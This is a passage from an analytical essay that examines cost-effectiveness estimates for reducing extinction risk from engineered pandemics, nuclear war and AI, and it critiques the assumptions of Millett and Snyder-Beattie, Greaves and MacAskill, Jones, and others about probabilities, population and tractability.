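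Thorstad answered both in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He argues that anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a dictator torturing everyone for a very long time, but naming it gives no reason to assign it a 1% probability. Most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another. The strong versions of the time of perils hypothesis combine several such claims: risk is startlingly high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low for a million years or more. He adds that assigning a nontrivial probability to each doubtful premise, including moral ones, reduces the expected value each time. Yetter-Chappell objected in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works and that his numbers were illustrations.

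Yetter-Chappell is right that a hypothesis can be probably false and still supply most of the expected value. Thorstad is right that the 1% needs an argument. But the 2017 article needs much less than Bentham's Bulldog does. If the alternative is a 20% risk in every century, a million-year future supplies half of the expected value once its probability reaches one in 2,000. Such a future would require later risk to fall by a factor of 2,000, not by four or five orders of magnitude. It is hard to see what evidence could push the probability of that fall far below one in 2,000, and just as hard to find evidence beyond a feeling for putting it at 5%.

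Ord suggests that critics should worry less about the size of these estimates than about relying on expected value at all. An estimate can be correct as an average and still get most of its value from an extreme and unlikely case. In Model 1's best case, the $250 billion has a one-in-5,000 chance of preventing extinction. If the long future has only a 1% chance of happening, the money has a one-in-500,000 chance of securing it. Many people would refuse to base a budget on such odds, and the formula doesn't show that they are wrong.

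Ord was also intrigued by an objection that Thorstad makes only in a footnote. The article estimates N and L separately and multiplies them, although riskier worlds probably have shorter futures. For example, there might be two equally likely worlds, a dangerous one where b is 4% and the expected future is five centuries, and a safe one where b is 0.01% and the expected future is 20,000 centuries. Averaging b and the length of the future separately gives about 2% and 10,000 centuries, which produces the article's 12 cents. Calculating the loss in each world before averaging gives about $23. The error disappears if disease is equally dangerous this century in both worlds, as the time of perils hypothesis allows.

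### A shrinking population

Even if humanity survives for a million years, its population may be below ten billion. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and most demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If fertility settles at 1.8 instead, the total is still only about 30 billion.

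Thirty billion lives of 75 years each total 2.25 × 10¹² life-years, about 1/4,400 of L. If that figure replaced L, saving a life-year would cost about $560 in Model 1's best case and $6.9 million in Model 2's worst case.

Fertility might recover if groups that have many children become most of the population, or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly even in the most fertile groups, that children only partly inherit their parents' preferences about family size, and that washing machines and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far. These are good reasons to doubt any particular recovery, but they are weak evidence about the next million years. Ord accepts that estimates of the future should include cases of permanent population collapse, but says that adding them would hardly change the expected value. By the same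 arithmetic as before, a 1% chance of a population of ten billion lasting a million years brings the cost back down to about $12.

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden raise an objection that is harder to answer by appealing to uncertainty. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count only the 50 years of life that each victim of an ordinary disaster loses, which assumes that the population later recovers. Alexandrie and Eden argue that it often doesn't recover in standard economic models of fertility. In these models, if a war destroys half the people and half the factories and farms, the survivors have about the same wages and wealth as before. They therefore have no reason to raise larger families, and every later generation is half the size it would have been.

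On this reasoning, a disaster in the article's table that kills 100,000 of ten billion people would leave the population permanently smaller by one person in 100,000, a loss of 10¹¹ life-years over a million years. Preventing 20% of such disasters would then cost $12.50 per life-year instead of $250,000, which is cheaper than anything in Models 2 and 3. Preventing extinction remains more cost-effective if the population always recovers to a limit set by food and land, as Thomas Malthus thought. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption of a steady ten billion people is consistent with that view, but it fits poorly with a world in which richer people have fewer children.

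### Leaving out the far future

Most policymakers answer mainly to people alive now and in the near future. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore repeat the calculation with a discount rate, which gives costs and benefits less weight the later they occur.

| | Cost per life-year at 1% | Cost per life-year at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Model 2 | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million |
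| Model 3 | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Rich countries typically consider anything under $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year cost-effective. Model 1's estimates meet that threshold, but those of the other two models don't, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that ordinary healthcare is more cost-effective on those two models. They maintain that preventing extinction is still more cost-effective than preventing small attacks. Model 2 doesn't support this, because its range overlaps the $250,000 to $2.5 million for such disasters. Discounting the 50 years that each disaster victim loses would raise those figures less than threefold, so the overlap would remain. With the same discounting, preventing ordinary pandemics would cost roughly $450 to $960 per life-year, less than Model 1's best case at either rate.

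Millett and Snyder-Beattie also say that the near-term case holds if the risk is above 0.0001 a year, a much stricter threshold than their own benchmark requires. At 5%, a risk of 0.0001 a year gives a cost of about $2,600, and the cost reaches $100,000 only when the risk falls to about 0.000003 a year.

The discounted figures probably err in both directions. A simple calculation reproduces them to within about 6% by spreading the $250 billion evenly over the century, discounting it, and treating the whole century's risk as falling at the start. Spreading the risk over the century too would raise the costs at a 5% discount rate about fivefold. But for people now alive, a pandemic that kills five billion is nearly as bad as one that kills everybody, and it is ten times as likely in Model 3. Counting those deaths, with the same 1% reduction in risk, would lower Model 3's costs at 5% by about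 the same factor.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, base their whole case on people now alive. They argue that governments can't base policy on the far future, because many voters don't regard the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, and because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. They apply standard cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They derive a 17% risk of such a catastrophe over the next century from Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. That gives the average US citizen about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

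If those estimates are anywhere near right, the argument for spending more doesn't need the far future. But their case depends on these uncertain estimates being fairly high. Engineered pandemics contribute only 3 percentage points to the total, so a much lower estimate for disease would leave most of the general case intact but remove much of the reason to spend the money on biosecurity.

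## Using the same calculation for other risks, including AI

Because the 2017 formula is not specific to disease, anyone with values of C, N, L and R for another danger can use it to calculate a cost per life or life-year and compare that with a benchmark, such as what a good charity spends to save a life. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* lists Ng's 2016 analysis of climate change in the same tradition as Matheny's work on asteroids.

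Turned upside down, the formula gives the number of life-years that each dollar saves:

life-years per dollar = (N × L) × (R / C)

N × L is the size of the problem, and R / C is the share of it that each dollar solves. Effective altruists use a similar test to choose causes and careers. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected. R / C covers both solvability and neglect, because the first people to work on a neglected problem can take the cheapest opportunities. 80,000 Hours thinks that choosing the right problem could multiply a person's impact by more than 100, and it now recommends working on AI above all.

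### Pandemics against bednets

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, used the 2017 figures to support a much broader claim, that our impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. Their benchmark is the insecticide-treated bednet. They take it that nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and look for something a society could buy that does better. (A version of the paper is now a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and Thorstad. The figures here are from the 2021 working paper.)

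They take C and R from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assume $250 billion for a 1% cut in risk. For N, they drop Model 1, the survey, and combine the other two models with a geometric mean, which keeps the higher estimate from dominating the lower one. This gives one in 22,000. They don't show the steps, but taking the geometric midpoint of Model 2's range and the sum of Model 3's terrorism and war estimates gives the same number.

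A 1% cut then lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 2.2 million, as Thornley, in *Summary*, his digest of the paper, puts it. Multiplying that by the expected number of future lives, and dividing by the 2.5 billion lots of $100 in the budget, gives these results:

| Estimate of the future | Expected future lives | Extra lives per $100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 10²⁴ | 200 million |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 200 |
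| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 0.02 |
| Bednets, for comparison | not counted | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, the health package is less cost-effective than bednets. This row matters most for the 2017 article because it describes ten billion people living on Earth for a million years, which is the article's L counted in lives. The other two rows rely on people settling space or on conscious digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they include the smaller ones for readers who don't want the case to depend on tiny probabilities of speculative scenarios. A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system would alone give the low estimate.

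The package loses narrowly to bednets, costing about $5,500 per life before rounding, against $4,000. An ordinary average of the same two models, which is the right one to use if each is equally likely to be correct, would give 0.04 lives per $100 and put the package ahead. Using the survey's 2% instead would give 8 lives per $100. The package also comes out ahead if we count life-years instead of lives. It costs about $55 per life-year, against the $100 that Thorstad uses for the best charities, because saving someone from malaria adds only the rest of a life, while a future person gains a whole one. But all of these figures assume that humanity lasts the full million years. If later risk is 1% a century, the package saves a hundredth as many lives and bednets are far better value.

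Greaves and MacAskill also estimate the cost-effectiveness of asteroid detection, for which the costs are much better known. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Following Newberry, they assume that an impact by an asteroid at least ten kilometres across would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. On the restricted estimate, the survey saved 0.05 lives per $100, twice as many as bednets. But finding the remaining asteroids of that size, at a cost of up to $1.2 billion, would save only 0.00003 lives per $100, over a thousand times fewer, because NASA had already found most of the dangerous objects. An estimate of R / C for one stage of the work can therefore be badly wrong for the next.

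Greaves and MacAskill extend the argument to individuals. A donor with $10,000 has a minute chance of preventing extinction, but can also save only a few lives with bednets, so the comparison is much the same as for a large donor unless large donations achieve disproportionately more than small ones. They apply the same reasoning to a graduate who contributes working years instead of money and is choosing between development economics and AI safety research.

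### A borrowed figure for nuclear war

Estimates of R are so scarce that people use estimates for one risk to assess another. In one post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author asked whether existential risks would still deserve priority if future people didn't count. For engineered disease, the author combined the 2017 article's $250 billion for a 1% cut in risk with Ord's 3% risk and eight billion living people, which gives about $104,000 per life. The author thought this too conservative, guessed that better-chosen work might be 10 to 100 times more effective, and settled on $1,000 per life.

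For nuclear war, the author assumed a 40% chance within a century, five billion deaths, and the same tractability as for disease, entered as $25 billion for a 1% cut:

$25 billion / (5 billion × 0.4 × 0.01) = $1,250 per life

The post gives no source for the $25 billion. It is a tenth of the 2017 figure of $250 billion, whereas the $1,000 for disease implies $2.4 billion, about a hundredth. The nuclear result would be $12,500 per life at $250 billion and $120 at $2.4 billion, compared with the $4,500 that the post uses for global health charities. Whether preventing nuclear war ranks above or below global health therefore depends on how optimistically one adjusts the 2017 figure, which is for clinics and veterinary services. There is also no reason to expect a dollar to do as much for arms control as for disease surveillance.

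### What a government would pay

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their calculation and do not use the 1% figure. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they project would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They put that chance at 1.85% for the decade, so the relative cut is about 5%, much more than the 2017 package achieves in a century.

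They defend the estimate of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine all the ways our world might be, given what we know, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in one in 1,000 of them. This makes the number easier to picture but provides no evidence for it.

Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, this benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test, and would still pass if it cut the risk by only 0.07 points. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points more reasonable, which would make the benefits several times the costs.

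The choice of benchmark matters as much as any of these inputs. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. That is far less than the $7 million a government might be willing to pay to save one citizen, but twenty times the cost of saving a life with bednets. A government could therefore accept Shulman and Thornley's case in full, while a donor who cared only about people alive today could still prefer to fund bednets.

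### AI

Greaves and MacAskill's other main example is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Expert estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI tend to fall between 1% and 10%, and the 2008 survey behind Model 1 gave a median of 5%. Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% to be conservative. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avoid at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.

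On the restricted estimate of the future, this is worth as much as saving 100 lives per $100, about 5,000 times their figure for pandemics. The higher N explains only a factor of 22. The rest comes from their assumption that a 1% cut in risk costs $250 billion for pandemics and $1 billion for AI. The pandemic calculation is derived from the 2017 article, but the AI calculation only has the same form, and its 1% is a separate judgement that happens to match.

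Greaves and MacAskill also try very pessimistic inputs, with 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% risk, and $1 billion removing only 0.001% of that risk. AI safety spending then saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets do. They consider this combination of inputs unreasonable, though they accept that this is contentious. If the risk (N) stays at 0.1%, the share of it removed (R) would have to fall to 0.00025% for AI safety to only match bednets. Anyone who accepts a million-year future can therefore be very pessimistic about AI safety work and still prefer it to bednets, so long as it does some good.

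*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, leaves future generations out of the calculation. It cites both Matheny, and Shulman and Thornley, but not the 2017 article. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, with each extra dollar achieving less than the one before. If an American life is valued at $10 million, the best amount to spend in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When he varies the inputs across 10 million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% and is zero in a third of them.

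The inputs don't seem to support the 15.8% figure, at least in the March 2025 version. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, removes a quarter of a 1% risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction of 0.25 percentage points is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollars, which return more than the average, return only about 40 cents each, so the best amount to spend would be nothing. The model appears to count only one year of spending that lasts ten years, which makes protection look ten times cheaper than it is. The simulations have the same problem.

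AI safety could still be a good investment. If the risk were 5%, the first dollars spent would return about $2 each. Jones's assumption about effectiveness is also extremely pessimistic, since it implies that the first 1% cut in the risk would cost about $800 billion, 800 times what Greaves and MacAskill assume.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk is as low as the most optimistic experts think. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But they compare a world with the risk to one in which the payment removes it completely, which in effect sets R at 100%. Their result therefore measures how much it is worth to eliminate the risk, while whether the world spends too little also depends on how much more spending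 would reduce it.

To see how much this matters, suppose surveys establish that N is 5% and a funder has $1 billion to spend. The table gives the cost per life saved, counting either the eight billion people now alive or the 10¹⁴ future lives in the restricted estimate.

| R: share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Cost per life, present people | Cost per life, future people |
| --- | --- | --- |
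| 1% | $250 | $0.02 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | $0.20 |
| 0.01% | $25,000 | $2 |
| 0.001% | $250,000 | $20 |
| 0 | no lives saved | no lives saved |

Greaves and MacAskill's assumption is the first row, and Jones's is close to the fourth. Counting only present people, AI safety is more cost-effective than bednets only if R is above roughly 0.06%, which is between those two assumptions. The result varies tenfold across the experts' usual range for N but 800-fold across the disagreement about R, so more surveys about the probability of catastrophe would not resolve most of the uncertainty.

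### What doesn't carry over

The World Bank's estimate has faults, but it covers the cost of things people know how to build, such as laboratories and veterinary services. There is no equivalent estimate for AI, where much of the money would pay for research, and nobody can say in advance what the research will find or whether developers will use it.

Spending on AI might also raise the risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, included this possibility in the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model it released in 2023. The model simulates the outcome for each of 150,000 random combinations of inputs. In most of them an existential risk project makes no difference, in some it saves humanity, and in a few it causes extinction. The placeholder settings for a very large AI project gave it a 97.3% chance of having no effect.

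By default, the model includes only the next 1,000 years. When users allow a longer future, a few extreme cases determine the average value of a project, so it switches between positive and negative from run to run and stabilizes only after billions of draws. When a project could either lower or raise the risk, R is a small difference between two guesses. For example, a project with a 2% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 1% chance of raising it by a tenth has an R of 0.1%. If the two chances are reversed, R is minus 0.1% and the project loses lives on average.

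L is also harder to define for AI. Greaves and MacAskill describe futures in which an AI system, or a dictator who controls one, rules permanently over a large population. Humanity survives under the dictator, so the 2017 formula would give a loss of zero. Counting the loss requires an estimate of how much worse a year of life is under such a regime. Millett and Snyder-Beattie could leave out quality adjustments because extinction removes the whole life-year, but under the dictator the entire loss is in quality of life. Greaves and MacAskill see an advantage in this, since people who don't mind whether future generations exist can still care how well those generations live.

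AI could also change the extinction risk in later centuries, which determines L. Suppose a benign AI would lower that risk from 1% a century to 0.01%, raising the value of surviving this century from 10¹⁴ life-years to 10¹⁶. Making such an AI one percentage point more likely would then gain about 10¹⁴ life-years, even if it prevented no extinction this century. Without that AI, cutting this century's extinction risk by one percentage point would gain only 10¹² life-years. An AI that helped attackers more than defenders would raise later risk and so reduce the value of preventing every other catastrophe. The formula treats L as fixed, so it can't measure the benefit of spending that mainly changes L.

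### From health systems to masks

Snyder-Beattie went on to lead biosecurity grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, and he now argues for particular measures instead of better health systems in general. One is a stockpile of reusable protective masks. He estimates that a mask costs about $10 and lasts 20 years in storage, or about 50 cents per person per year.

The cost of masks, C, is much better defined than the 2017 package's $250 billion. Masks for eight billion people would cost $4 billion a year, or $400 billion over a century, before storage and distribution. To match the package's cost-effectiveness, they would have to cut the risk of extinction by 1.6%. There is some reason to expect a larger reduction, because an attacker can design a pathogen to resist a vaccine or drug much more easily than to pass through a filter. Laboratories can measure how well the filter works, but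 R also depends on whether people would get the masks in time, wear them properly and keep food and power supplies running. Estimating that for a pandemic that could kill everyone still requires judgement.
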